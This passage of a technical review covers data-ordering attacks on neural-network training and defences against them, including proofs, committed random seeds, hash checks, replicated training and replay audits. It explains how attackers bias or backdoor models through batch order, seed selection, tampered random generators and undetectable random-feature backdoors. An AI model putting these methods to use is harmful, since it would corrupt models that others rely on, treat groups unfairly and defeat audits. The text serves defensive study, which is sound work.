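worst permutations: e^(−K/5κ²) + 1/K²

random permutations, on average: e^(−K/5κ²) + 1/(NK²)

ignoring logarithms and constants that depend on the problem. The first line holds for every sequence of permutations the adversary could pick.

These rates match the pattern in the table. The proof uses a learning rate η that falls roughly in proportion to 1/(NK) as the planned training gets longer. Under the worst order, the distance from the solution is proportional to Nη, and therefore to 1/K, so the squared distance is proportional to 1/K². Under a random order, √N replaces N in the distance.

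Das and colleagues conclude that their analysis explains why reshuffling attacks work, because the worst order makes the bound N times as large. The larger bound supports the claim that an attacker can slow training, but under the theorem's conditions, the attacked model still approaches the right solution. The theorem therefore can't explain why the image classifiers attacked in 2021 stayed close to random guessing, and the cause must be something outside its assumptions.

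The conditions are strict. In the example with two losses, the learning rate can be at most about 0.016, so 0.01 is allowed but 0.1 is too large. The 1/K² term is the larger of the two only once the number of epochs K is at least 10κ² log K, where κ is the condition number. Even for a small condition number of 10, that takes about 9,100 epochs.

A second version of the theorem drops the curvature requirement and needs only the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the squared gradient norm is at least a positive constant times the gap between the loss and its minimum. Such a loss need not be convex, but its gradient can be zero only at a global minimum. The worst-case rate is again about 1/K². With the same condition number of 10, this rate applies after about 12 million epochs.

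### When training has few epochs

Real training uses far fewer epochs, and order can do much more harm in that case. Kim, Cha and Yun (2025), in *Incremental Gradient Descent with Small Epoch Counts is Surprisingly Slow*, explain why the usual proofs fail. The learning rate has to be below about 1/(NM) to keep the model from moving far within an epoch, and at least about 1/(NmK) to reach the solution in K epochs. A learning rate can meet both conditions only if K is greater than κ.

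For shorter training, a fixed order is provably slow on some constructed problems at any constant learning rate. In one, the minima of the individual losses are the corners of a regular polygon. The parameters circle the centre, where the average loss is lowest, and never get closer to it.

The most extreme case allows some individual losses to curve downwards, although their average still curves upwards everywhere. The final loss then exceeds its minimum by at least about

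(G²/M)e^(κ/2K)

where G now measures how much the individual gradients differ from their average. This holds until the error reaches a ceiling set by the starting distance. With a condition number of 1,000, the exponential factor is about 150 after 100 epochs and about 22,000 if training has only 50. In their experiments on this problem, the fixed order did extremely badly, while other ways of choosing permutations remained stable.

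This is the best theoretical support for the idea that order alone can ruin training. But the problem has just two parameters, and Kim and colleagues designed the losses and their order together, whereas an attacker must use the losses that the dataset and model provide.

Guarantees for the worst order are better when training runs for enough epochs. In *On the Last-Iterate Convergence of Shuffling Gradient Methods*, Liu and Zhou (2024) proved a convergence rate of 1/K², where K is the number of epochs, for any permutations when the individual losses are convex and their average is strongly convex (its curvature stays above some positive number). Their bound applies to the final model, while many older ones apply only to an average over the training run. Kim and colleagues then found a problem on which a fixed order is that slow up to logarithmic factors, so the general guarantee can't be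 improved by more than those factors.

### Losses with many minima

A neural network's loss is not convex, so no theorem can promise that SGD finds the best solution. The usual substitute is a bound on the average squared gradient during training. Koloskova and colleagues proved one for any data order at all. After T steps, it is at most of the order of

(L(θ₁) − L*)/(ηT) + M²η²S²

where L* is the lowest possible loss and S is the largest running total of gradient errors. They measure this total over stretches of about 1/(14Mη) steps, since the model moves too far over longer stretches for the gradients at its starting point to be relevant.

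The result allows learning rates η up to about 1/(14M), regardless of the number of batches N, whereas earlier proofs required rates N times lower. At high rates, however, the bound can become so large that it rules out almost no behaviour. When every batch appears once per epoch, the second term can reach about MηNσ², where σ² is the variance of the batch gradients. An epoch of CIFAR-10 with batches of 32 has 1,563 steps, so at the highest allowed rate the term can exceed 100σ², compared with 0.07σ² for batches drawn at random with replacement.

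### Orders that beat random ones

The same theory shows that a good order keeps the running total of gradient errors small. *GraB* (Lu, Guo and De Sa, 2022) turns this into a practical algorithm called gradient balancing. During an epoch, the algorithm subtracts an estimate of the average gradient from each example's gradient in turn, then gives the result a plus or minus sign to keep the signed running total close to zero. The next epoch uses the examples with a plus in their existing order, followed by those with a minus in reverse order.

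This works because the sum of the plus gradients up to any point is half the ordinary running total plus half the signed running total. If the signed running total is close to zero, the new order roughly halves the old running total, and repeating this every epoch reduces it further.

Sorting stored gradients would take far more memory than GraB, which stores only a few vectors the size of the model's parameter vector. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, sorting would mean storing about 17 billion numbers. GraB also reached lower losses than fresh random permutations on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and language tasks, and did better on validation data.

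The table compares the guarantees for long training, again without constants and logarithms:

| Loss | What the bound measures | Worst order | Random order | GraB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | Loss above the minimum | 1/K² | 1/(NK²) | 1/(N²K²) |
| Non-convex | Average squared gradient | 1/K^(2/3) | 1/(N^(1/3)K^(2/3)) | 1/(N^(2/3)K^(2/3)) |

With 1,000 batches, the bound for a random order is 1,000 times lower than the worst-case bound in the first row, but only 10 times lower in the second. The constants can matter as much as N. Kim and colleagues point out that one constant in GraB's guarantee grows with the square root of the number of parameters.

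An order chosen to help training can still do badly. Lu and colleagues show that for some sets of gradients, the greedy order that helped with single-class batches lets the running total grow in proportion to N, which is as bad as a hostile order and worse than a random one.

An attacker could reverse GraB's objective and search for the order with the largest running total, which would target the quantity in the theorems more directly than sorting by loss does. With batches of 128, also grouping examples with similar gradients could make the total up to about 11 times as large.

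### What the guarantees leave open for a neural network

A small gradient doesn't determine which of a network's many minima training has reached. A model with a backdoor can have a small gradient on ordinary training data, and so can one that treats women unfairly.

The bounds also apply to the training loss, so they don't rule out overfitting, which probably hurt the 2021 models trained on replayed batches. The non-convex bound averages over all steps, so it can stay low even when the last few steps are harmful, as they were in the fairness experiments.

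The guarantees that reach a useful accuracy also require smaller learning rates than are often used in practice. They require Nη to be well below 1 when M is 1, and lower still when curvature is sharp, but Beneventano's figures showed that Nη is often well above 1. The theorems cover plain SGD, without momentum or Adam, and assume that regrouping the examples leaves each example's loss unchanged, which isn't true with batch normalisation.

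Batch replacement violates the most basic premise of convergence theory, that the gradients of an epoch add up to the full gradient. In the example with two losses, an attacker who sends A twice for every B moves the solution to about −0.33 when the learning rate is small. Lowering the rate further doesn't bring it back to −0.6.

Koloskova and colleagues' theorem also covers training that always uses the same example. The second term of their bound then becomes the squared difference between that example's gradient and the full gradient. This term does not depend on the learning rate, and they prove that no better guarantee is possible. Lowering the learning rate therefore gives some protection against reordering and reshuffling, but none against replacement.

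### Training on all the data at once

Full-batch training removes the effect of data order, apart from tiny rounding errors. In the example with two losses, θ converges to exactly −0.6. Full-batch training is the case N = 1 in the theorem of Das and colleagues, where the error from ordering disappears.

Full-batch training takes only one step per pass over the data. To take as many steps as 100 ordinary epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 32, it would need about 156,000 passes. The exact gradient allows larger steps, so training would need fewer passes than this, but rarely few enough to be practical for a large network.

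Larger batches are a compromise, since having fewer of them leaves the attacker fewer choices. Even a full batch gives no protection against replacement.

### An adversary who controls delays

In asynchronous training, a hostile scheduler can do damage even if every batch is random, as *Game of Threads* shows. *The Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Asynchronous Shared Memory* (Alistarh, De Sa and Konstantinov, 2018) had already studied this problem theoretically. In their model, the scheduler knows the algorithm and sees the outcome of every random draw before it decides which thread runs next.

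They demonstrate the danger with the loss ½θ² and two threads. Both calculate a gradient at the starting point θ₀. The scheduler pauses one and lets the other take τ steps, then releases the first. Without noise, the parameter ends at

((1 − η)^τ − η)θ₀

With η = 0.1 and τ = 50, normal training would have reduced the distance from the minimum to 0.5 per cent of its starting value. Applying the old gradient raises it to 9.5 per cent, about the distance after 22 steps of normal training. Applying it after 500 steps instead would leave almost the same distance, so at a fixed learning rate the slowdown grows in proportion to the delay.

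A lower learning rate limits the damage. For strongly convex losses, Alistarh and colleagues prove that a simple variant of SGD slows down by a factor of at most about √(τₘₐₓn), where n is the number of threads and τₘₐₓ is the largest number of updates that can overlap with any one update. With 8 threads and a τₘₐₓ of 800, this bound is about 80 instead of 800. But their analysis covers only whether training comes close to the solution at some point, not whether it stays there, so it doesn't rule out a late attack like the one in *Game of Threads*.

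*Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* (Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues, September 2026) presents a defence against another kind of adversary. A server applies updates from many machines, called clients, as they arrive, so a malicious client can dominate the training by flooding the server with updates. The paper's algorithm, Throttle, gives a client's first update in a round a weight of 1/n, where n is now the number of clients. Its later updates get weights of 1/q, 1/q², 1/q³ and so on, for some q greater than 1. The round ends when every client has reported, and all clients then restart from the same model.

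One client's weights add up to less than 1/n + 1/(q − 1), however many updates it sends. Throttle also limits the length of each update. In tests on handwritten digits with 5 malicious clients out of 25, Throttle generally kept higher accuracy than earlier methods, even when malicious updates made up to 94 per cent of the total. But against one standard attack, Empire, its accuracy was about 60 per cent, compared with 94 to 96 per cent for the best alternatives.

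The theoretical guarantee is also limited by an error proportional to G²b²/(q − 1)², where b is the number of malicious clients and G is the largest possible gradient. More training doesn't necessarily remove this error. With five malicious clients and q = 2, the expression equals 25G², even though the squared gradient can never exceed G². A much larger q gives a useful bound but makes the server rely mostly on each client's first update, which gives up most of the speed of asynchronous training.

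Throttle's rounds also make it vulnerable to delays. As written, a round continues until the slowest client reports. If one client never reports, the weights of all the others shrink towards zero and training nearly stops. Otsuka and colleagues did not test this case. They did test a client that slept for 100 times its computing time after each update, and it had little effect on progress per gradient.

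## Protecting the shuffle

Developers who rely on a random data order have to make sure they get one. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* concludes that they must "show the provenance of randomness used to select batches and datapoints", meaning where the random numbers came from. The paper doesn't explain how, and its main experiments don't test a defence. The announcement on Light Blue Touchpaper adds a rule from cryptography, that nobody should let an attacker near the random number generator. Standard cryptographic tools can turn these demands into a procedure.

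### From a fixed dataset to a checked order

The developer first commits to a fixed dataset. They number the examples, hash each one together with its number and label, and publish one hash of the whole list. If anyone later alters, adds or removes an example, the dataset will no longer match the published hash. This stops later poisoning, but it doesn't remove poison already in the data or constrain the order in which training uses the examples.

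The developer then needs a seed that nobody could choose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) discusses three ways to get randomness for an untrusted trainer. The customer can supply it, the trainer can prove they drew it correctly, or several servers can generate it together, as long as at least one server is honest.

In a simple version of the third method, each server publishes the hash of a secret number. Once all the hashes are public, the servers reveal their numbers, and the seed is a hash of all the numbers. Whoever controls the last server to reveal its number can work out the seed first and might withhold the number if the seed is unfavorable. A new draw would give them another chance, so withholding a number has to carry a penalty. A public lottery could also provide the seed if the developer names the draw in advance.

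A seed that nobody chose protects the shuffle only if it determines the whole order. For each epoch, the sampler can hash the seed, the epoch number and each example's number together, then sort the examples by the results. Anyone with the seed can repeat this to confirm, for instance, that example 17 belongs in position 4,203 of epoch 12. A sampler that sorts by loss would produce a different list. But even a correct list doesn't protect the order if the storage returns a different genuine example from the one requested and nobody checks.

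The training program therefore has to hash each example as it arrives, together with its label and the number that belongs in that position, and compare the result with the fixed list. This catches both swapped examples and batch replacement, because a repeated example takes a place that belongs to another. Replaying the first epoch's batches probably caused most of the damage from batch reordering in 2021. The check prevents this too, because the expected order changes every epoch.

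The check should run as late as possible. If it runs before the examples enter the prefetch buffer, an attacker who controls the buffer can still rearrange them. Augmentation changes an image and therefore its hash, so the program must augment the images after the check, using random numbers from the same seed.

Someone who controls the training program can skip the check, and outsiders would then have to replay some of the training to notice. The check also doesn't control when updates take effect, so it wouldn't stop the attack in *Game of Threads*.

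### Trying 1,000 seeds

A dishonest developer who can choose the seed can bias a model without tampering with the sampler. They could train the model with 1,000 seeds and keep the version that best serves a hidden aim, such as rejecting more loan applications from women. If the results follow a normal distribution, the best of 1,000 is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. The best of ten already averages 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and trying a million seeds raises this to only 4.9. No test of the random numbers would reveal the choice, because the order comes from an ordinary seed and a sound generator.

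The standard deviation of overall accuracy across training runs is usually small. Yuan, Oprea and Tan (2023), in *Dropout Attacks*, trained an ordinary image classifier on CIFAR-100 five times. The best run scored 61.9 per cent and the average was 60.9. The best of five normal draws is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so one standard deviation was roughly 0.9 points, and the best of 1,000 runs would be nearly 3 points above the average. This is a rough estimate from only five runs, which may have differed in initial weights and dropout as well as data order.

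A developer probably has more room to make a model unfair to a small group. Ganesh and colleagues showed that fairness scores depend heavily on the data order, and *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* found large differences for Black speakers between speech models with different seeds. Those seeds could affect more than the order, so the second result doesn't show how much a developer could gain by choosing the order alone.

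Some of the apparent gain would also disappear on new data. If half the variance between runs comes from the limited size of the test set, the developer is partly selecting runs that scored well by luck, and only half of the 3.2 standard deviations would remain.

Training 1,000 models is affordable for a small classifier but not for a large language model. Some searches for a seed need no training, though. For example, the credit-scoring company wants to start with ten rich men and ten poor women. If each group makes up a tenth of the dataset, a random order starts this way with a probability of about 2 in 10¹⁵. If the shuffle fills positions in order from the first, checking a seed takes only 20 draws. With 1,000 processors each checking a million seeds a second, the search would take about six days. About 34,000 of the possible 64-bit seeds would work, but almost certainly none of the 32-bit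 seeds would. Even if the company found a seed, there is little evidence that the first twenty examples matter.

When a public seed is drawn after the dataset is fixed, the developer gets only one shuffle and gains nothing on average. If the seed came first, they could make 1,000 versions, each leaving out a different unimportant example to change the order, and keep the best one. They could do much the same with tiny changes to the learning rate, so they also have to fix the code and settings before the draw.

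The developer must also commit to a stopping point. Ganesh and colleagues found that fairness varied about as much between the epochs of one run as between separate runs, so a developer free to release the model from any of 200 epochs could gain up to about 2.7 standard deviations in fairness with a single honestly chosen seed. The developer could also start many runs, get a public seed for each and release only the best model, so the public record must include abandoned runs.

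### Tampering with the generator

An attacker who can't choose the seed might alter the random number generator instead. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) tested this on randomised smoothing, a method for measuring how robust a classifier's prediction is. The method adds normally distributed noise to an input many times and counts how often the classifier gives each label. From these counts, it calculates a radius within which changes to the input should not change the predicted label.

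The researchers modified PCG64, the default generator in the numerical library NumPy, so that the noise was no longer normally distributed. They then calculated radii for 500 CIFAR-10 images, with 10,000 noisy copies of each. The table shows the effect of three versions, and how many of 1,000 samples passed a test that compares the numbers of zeros and ones:

| Change to the noise | Largest overstatement of the radius | Images with a radius overstated by at least half | Samples that passed |
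|---|---|---|---|
| All negative numbers made positive | 81 times | 28% | 0 |
| Some negative numbers made positive | 18 times | 9% | 299 |
| Some numbers moved closer to zero | 6 times | 7% | 309 |

A sound random number generator should pass the test at least 980 times. The test is from a suite published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Dahiya and colleagues say in their summary that the suite fails to detect their attack, but for the two subtler versions this is true only of short samples. The samples in the table had a million bits each. Pass rates fell sharply only above 100,000 bits, and NIST recommends a minimum of 100 bits for this test.

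This attack doesn't carry over easily to data order. A random order of 50,000 examples takes about 700,000 random bits, so a similar bias would probably show up within an epoch or two. A fixed bias in the generator also wouldn't sort examples by loss, because it has no connection to which ones are hard. An attacker would do better with a generator that works normally but switches to a prepared order in one chosen epoch. Tests run before training wouldn't catch that, but the position check would.

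Dahiya and colleagues argue that the generators careful cryptographers build are too slow for many machine-learning applications, because they take several thousand instructions per number. They also consider constant testing impractical because the NIST suite takes hours. Generator speed matters much less for shuffling. Their experiment needed about 31 million random numbers for each image, while shuffling CIFAR-10 takes about 50,000 per epoch. At 5,000 instructions each, that adds 250 million instructions per epoch, which take well under a second on a modern processor.

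### Other random choices in training

Protecting the order leaves other random choices open to attack, such as which units dropout switches off. Yuan and colleagues let an attacker choose these units while keeping the usual number switched off. When the attacker always switched off the most active units in one layer, test accuracy fell from 82.8 to 10.5 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 60.9 to 1.0 per cent on CIFAR-100.

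A more selective version reserved a tenth of the layer's units for a handful of examples from one class, which made the model predict that class too often. On CIFAR-100, the share of predictions of that class that were correct fell from 81.7 to 47.1 per cent, while overall accuracy stayed about normal at 61.2 per cent. The attacked figures come from the best of five runs, because an attacker can repeat the training and keep the best result. The normal figures are averages, so the comparison includes a small amount of seed selection.

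Yuan and colleagues claim that their attacks give finer control than data ordering attacks, and their results support this. But their attacker acts inside the network at every step, and the most precise attacks also need the labels. They admit that their implementation took about as much effort as modifying the training software.

Goldwasser and colleagues showed that in some cases no practical test of the random numbers can reveal tampering. Their main example is a classifier built on random features of the form

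cos(2π(g·x + b))

where x is the input, and g and b are random. Normally, each g comes from a normal distribution. The dishonest trainer instead draws every g so that its product with a secret vector k is close to a half-integer, such as 0.5 or 3.5. Adding k to the input then shifts the angle by roughly an odd multiple of π and reverses the sign of nearly every feature. The classifier takes the sign of a weighted sum of these features, so its answer flips as well.

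The training data and the rest of the algorithm stay the same. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient test can tell the tampered model from a clean one, even with access to the weights, the training data and the random numbers. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) built this backdoor with ordinary numerical software and detected no difference from clean models.

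The proof doesn't cover data order or ordinary deep networks. It is relevant to the shuffle because it shows that random numbers can pass every practical test and still serve an attacker, so their source matters more than whether they look random. One public seed could determine the data order as well as the initial weights, dropout and augmentation.

### Keeping the order secret

A public seed lets everyone predict the order, which can help some attackers. In *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC*, Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues (2025) studied secure multiparty computation, in which several servers train a model together on data that none of them can read. In the protocols they attacked, a dishonest server can add an error of its choice to the result of a multiplication. The server can't see which example it is affecting, but it can work this out if it knows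 the order.

Two attacks on fairness required the attacker to know where the target group's examples were in the data. The researchers trained small models on US census records from five states and tried to make them less accurate for Californians. One method exaggerated the gradients from the Californian examples and pushed them towards one answer. It lowered a neural network's accuracy by 7.2 points for California and 2.7 for the other states. The other method cancelled the Californian gradients but did little to single out the state, with losses of 3.6 and 2.9 points.

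The server didn't need the order to plant a backdoor, because it added the same harmful gradient whatever the example was. In logistic regression, the backdoor worked almost every time. In privacy attacks, the server could expose an example without the order, but it couldn't choose which one.

Hiding the order might stop some of these attacks, though Jagielski and colleagues didn't test it as a defence. They suggest protecting the final step of the model's prediction, which in one existing system takes less than 1 per cent of the computing time. This would stop the attacks that exaggerate gradients even if the order were public.

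Keeping the shuffle secret gives little protection against a data ordering attack, because the attacker imposes a new order and doesn't need to predict the original one. An attacker in the storage system also sees each request as it arrives. Similarly, the operating system in *Game of Threads* could recognise useful batches even though the seed was secret.

A developer can still keep the data order secret during training while using a seed that nobody chose. Before the public draw, they publish the hash of a secret number. They then derive the order from both the secret number and the publicly drawn one, and reveal the secret after training. The developer can't pick the order because they committed to their number before the draw, and outsiders can't predict the order until the secret is revealed. The developer could refuse to reveal the secret after an unwelcome result, so failing to reveal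 it should count against the model.

### Evidence and costs

These protections come mostly from theory or from tests against other attacks:

| Protection | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hash check on every example | Part of the *Game of Threads* prototype, which faced an attack on timing | One hash per example per epoch |
| Randomness the trainer didn't choose | Proposed by Goldwasser and colleagues | An outside source, or a proof that takes far more work than the training |
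| Random numbers signed by secure hardware | Proposed by Yuan and colleagues for dropout | Changes to the training software |
| Verifiable random functions, whose outputs come with a proof | Proposed by Yuan and colleagues for dropout | Creating and checking the proofs |
| Statistical tests of the generator | Tested by Dahiya and colleagues on altered noise | Hours for the full NIST suite |

Goldwasser and colleagues warn that their remedies suit a customer who only rents computing power, but are much harder to use when the provider also supplies the expertise and decides how to train the model.

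Hashing takes fairly little storage and computation. With 32-byte hashes, the list for CIFAR-10 takes 1.6 megabytes, and the list for the 146 million sequences in a full Pythia run takes 4.7 gigabytes. If one processor core hashes a gigabyte a second, it can check an epoch of CIFAR-10 in 0.15 seconds and all of Pythia's text in about ten minutes. Fetching the examples may take longer. Training systems often read large datasets in long continuous stretches and shuffle them in a buffer, because reading single examples from random places is slow. A developer could shuffle the dataset on disk in the committed order, but would have to reshuffle it for every new epoch.

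An experiment on the position check would need to measure the delay the check adds on a real training system and test whether an attacker can still rearrange the data between the check and the training step. It wouldn't need to measure the check's accuracy, since an example either matches its place or doesn't.

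## Checking which order was used

The position check works only if the developer fixed the order in advance. Otherwise, they can still look for signs of tampering in the batches that reached the model. They need each example's hash, label and loss, recorded as close to the training step as possible. All the losses should come from one saved copy of the model, because losses from the model being trained change as it learns. Scoring the whole dataset this way takes about a third of the computation of a training epoch, by the usual estimate.

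### Signs of a hostile order

Regrouping examples by loss is easy to spot. Suppose the losses of 50,000 examples roughly follow a normal distribution and an attacker sorts the examples by loss into batches of 128. The 128 highest losses average 3.1 standard deviations above the mean. The average of a random batch has a standard error of 1/√128, or 0.088 standard deviations, so the top batch's average is about 35 standard errors above the mean.

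Other attacks need other measurements. The table gives calculated values for 50,000 examples in ten classes of equal size. The batches contain 128 examples in the first two rows and 32 in the rest.

| Attack | Measurement | Random order | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrouping, sorted by loss | Highest batch average, in standard errors above the mean | About 3 | About 35 |
| Regrouping, oscillating inwards | Spread of losses in the first batch, in standard deviations | About 1 | About 3.3 |
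| Single-class batches | Most examples of one label in any batch | About 11 | 32 |
| Reordering, sorted by loss | Correlation between a batch's position and its loss | Usually within 0.05 of zero | Close to 1 or −1 |
| Replay of old batches | Pairs of examples that share a batch in two successive epochs | About 480 of 775,000 | All 775,000 |
| Replacement, ten extra batches | Repeated examples in the epoch | 0 | Up to 320 |

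With an oscillating order, a batch's average loss can look normal even when the spread of losses within it doesn't. When an attacker applies the same order to whole batches, losses alternate between high and low from one batch to the next, with no overall trend.

Real losses are rarely normally distributed. Late in training, most are close to zero and a few are large. The developer can allow for this by shuffling the recorded losses into random batches 1,000 times and comparing the real batches with the shuffled ones.

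An attacker could try to stay below the threshold by sorting the data only slightly. With 391 batches per epoch, the variance of the batch averages normally stays within about 20 per cent of its expected value over one epoch, and within about 2 per cent over 100 epochs. The 2021 experiments sorted the data completely, so they don't show whether slight sorting would do any harm.

*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* argues that simple countermeasures are hard to deploy because two of its four attack variants use every example exactly once. Counting how often each example is used would not detect those two variants, but testing the batch losses still could.

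LeDoux claims that order can influence a model without any existing data audit detecting it. This is true of audits that look only at the dataset, but anyone who looked at the batches would notice the stride order that LeDoux used for modular addition. Each batch of 256 contained only eight or nine different values of the first number, while a random batch would contain about 253.

Gradient matching is harder to detect. In the 2021 backdoor attack, each attack batch was the best of 300 random candidates. A randomly shuffled epoch with batches of 32 has 1,563 batches, so about five of them would match the attacker's target gradient just as well by chance. Ten such batches in a row would be suspicious, but only to someone who knew the target gradient. The attacker could also pass a count of repeated examples by using only those that the model hasn't yet seen in that epoch.

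A short chosen opening may pass every test in the table, because it fits into a batch or two, uses each example once, and leaves the rest of the epoch random. The loss also helps little at this stage, because an untrained classifier with ten classes typically has a loss of about 2.3 on every example. At the hypothetical credit-scoring company, the developer would have to check the first batch for sex and income together. The ReLU opening would be even harder to recognise, since its examples needn't share any visible feature.

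### Repeating the training on other servers

A client who pays a cloud company to train a model may not see the batches. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) propose checking one company's work against that of others. A primary server does the whole training run and returns the model every k steps. For some of these intervals, the client also sends the starting model, the data and the settings to other servers, which train for the same k steps.

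The honest servers don't return identical models, because they shuffle the data differently. The client therefore compares how the models behave, using a measure called Zest. Zest covers up parts of some reference images, records each model's predictions, and works out which parts of each image affected them. Two honest models should give similar results, while a model with a backdoor should differ from the honest models and from models with other backdoors. The client looks for the tightest cluster of distances between pairs of models and tests whether the primary server's model belongs to it.

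The researchers tested this mainly on image classifiers, in 15 runs with eight honest and eight dishonest servers each. The method caught all 120 dishonest servers and wrongly accused one honest server, so it judged 99.6 per cent of the servers correctly. The paper's abstract incorrectly gives that figure as the share of dishonest servers identified. Dishonest servers that knew about Zest and trained their models to imitate an honest one still failed to pass. When the client compared parameters instead of behaviour, a dishonest server could pass by lowering its learning rate.

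The method needs about six honest servers to keep its accuracy above 95 per cent. If the client repeats m stretches on n servers, the extra work is

m × k × (n − 1) training steps

and the chance of covering an attack that lasts a single step is mk/T, where T is the length of the full run. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, k was 2,000 and T was about 90,000. With eight servers, repeating five stretches would add 70,000 steps, or 78 per cent of the original training, for an 11 per cent chance of covering that step. An attacker who needs many steps, or has to renew a fading backdoor, is easier to catch.

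Jia and colleagues don't include an ordering attack in their main experiments. They mention such attacks in two footnotes, and argue that a batch chosen to plant a backdoor would still give an unusual update. This is plausible for a single step, but their stretches of training lasted about five epochs, and the honest servers' different random orders already made the models differ. Regrouping that reduced a classifier to random guessing would clearly stand out, but an order that made the model less fair might not, since Ganesh and colleagues found large differences in fairness between ordinary random orders.

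The servers also have to get their data independently. If an attacker controls a storage system that supplies all of them, every server could receive the same hostile order and return a similar model. Specifying the exact order would not solve this problem, but it would let the client see much smaller deviations, because the models from honest servers should then differ only through rounding errors.

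### Transcripts of a training run

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced the training logs that Thudi and colleagues learned to forge. Each log contains the parameters, the batches, signatures of the examples, and details such as the optimiser and its settings. A verifier checks the log by repeating some of the training steps.

The scheme was originally meant to prove who had trained a model. An impostor who had stolen the finished parameters would have to invent a training history for them, and the scheme only had to make this more expensive than training a new model. An auditor checking data order faces a stronger opponent, because the developer did train the model and may be willing to spend more on hiding how it was trained than the training itself cost.

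Researchers soon found ways to fake these records, including in the follow-up paper *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022). A cheater can pick starting parameters that look random but lie close to the finished model, or invent examples whose gradients lead towards it. They can also join the beginning of one training run to the end of another, adding weighted averages of the two models to divide the suspicious jump between them into smaller ones.

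Repeating all the training would catch many of these tricks but is rarely practical. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) points out that this would take as much computation as all the original training runs combined, and that developers would probably refuse to reveal their data, parameters and settings.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, found a cheaper test that bears directly on order. It uses the fact that language models remember recent training text especially well. For an example d and saved parameters W, they define memorisation as

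M(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d

In one experiment, a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model was trained for 18,000 steps and saved every 1,000. Memorisation of each data segment was highest in the copy saved just after the model trained on it, then gradually faded. A comparison with a different random order confirmed that the pattern depended on the actual training order.

To test a claimed order, the verifier picks some examples said to belong to one segment and measures how much the model's memorisation of them rose during that segment. The verifier then compares each rise with the median for all the training data. If the claim is false and the examples came from random places, about half should be above the median. With 100 such examples, the chance of 65 or more being above it is about 0.2 per cent. Choi and colleagues estimate that their new checks together take about 1.3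 per cent as much computation as the original training if the verifier samples 1 per cent of the data.

The test is too coarse to rule out most ordering attacks. Each segment in the GPT-2 experiment contained about 490 million tokens. An attacker could sort all the text within a segment by loss, and every example would still be in the right segment. Saving the model more often would shorten the segments but would require more storage.

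Memorisation also appeared weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate was low. This is a serious gap, because the fairness experiments suggest that the last batches can matter most. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol can't yet detect small additions of data, such as those used to insert backdoors. Ten attack batches in 18,000 would be a similarly small change.

The verifier can also repeat whole segments, which is a much finer test. But if nothing looks suspicious and they pick two of the 18 segments at random, they have only an 11 per cent chance of picking the one with the attack.

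### Exact repetition on different hardware

A verifier who reruns a segment of training can detect a small change in data order only if its effect can be distinguished from rounding error. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) removed this uncertainty by making different types of GPU produce exactly the same model, in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*.

Their method calculates each layer in 64-bit precision and rounds the result to 32 bits, which removes most of the small differences between GPUs. But sometimes two GPUs' results fall on either side of a rounding boundary. When rounding to whole numbers, for example, 2.4999 becomes 2 and 2.5001 becomes 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded results close to a boundary, and the auditor corrects any of its own that went the other way.

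This gave identical parameters on three types of GPU for both a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Shakespeare. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The auditor needed only about 25 corrections per step, but the trainer had to save far more because it couldn't predict which ones the auditor would need. For ResNet-50, the compressed rounding log took 96 megabytes per step, or about 7.5 terabytes for the full run.

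If training can be repeated exactly, the two sides can compare hashes of the model instead of its parameters. Each side arranges its hashes in a Merkle tree, in which each hash above the bottom row is calculated from the two below it. If the top hashes match, so does every saved model. If they differ, the two sides follow the mismatch down the tree to the first point where their models diverged. The ResNet-50 run had about 78,000 steps, so even with a saved hash for every step, the search would take only 17 rounds.

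This is a much stronger check on order than the memorisation test. If the client specifies the order and the trainer swaps two batches, the parameters will almost certainly differ, and so will their hashes. But an honest auditor has to repeat the entire run, which requires the data and, for fine-tuning, the original model.

A cryptographic proof of correct training would remove the need for an auditor, but it takes far more computation. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that took 22 minutes for one training step on 16 images, compared with 6 seconds for their own method. At that rate, 78,000 steps would take more than three years.

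### A faithful record of a hostile order

If a developer sorts the data by loss, trains on it in that order, and records every batch truthfully, an exact replay will produce the same model and the transcript will pass. The replay shows that this order leads to this model, but not that the developer drew the order at random. To check that, the auditor has to calculate the order from a committed seed and compare it with the transcript.

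Choi and colleagues limit the developer's control over the order by deriving the seed from a hash of the dataset. Changing one bit of one example changes the whole order, so the developer can't design examples for particular places in it. But the seed also includes a 32-bit number that the developer chooses, which allows them to run several experiments on the same data. This lets them choose among about 4.3 billion orders for each version of the dataset. Drawing the number publicly would remove that choice.

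Srivastava and colleagues considered a similar loophole in their own method. A trainer who knows which GPU the auditor will use could choose some of the rounding directions to favour one model over another. They argue that this gives the trainer little power, because changing the data order affects the model much more than rounding does. They add that a client who would accept a model trained in any random order is unlikely to object to one that differs only in its rounding. By the same reasoning, a client who leaves the order open gives the trainer far more power than the choice of rounding does.

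Whether a replay exposes an outside attacker depends on what they tampered with. If it was the trainer's disk, an auditor who uses a clean copy of the data will get a different model. If it was the sampler and the auditor runs the same code, the replay will repeat the attack exactly and nothing will look wrong. The auditor therefore needs a separately written sampler that follows the published rule.

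### Traces in the finished model

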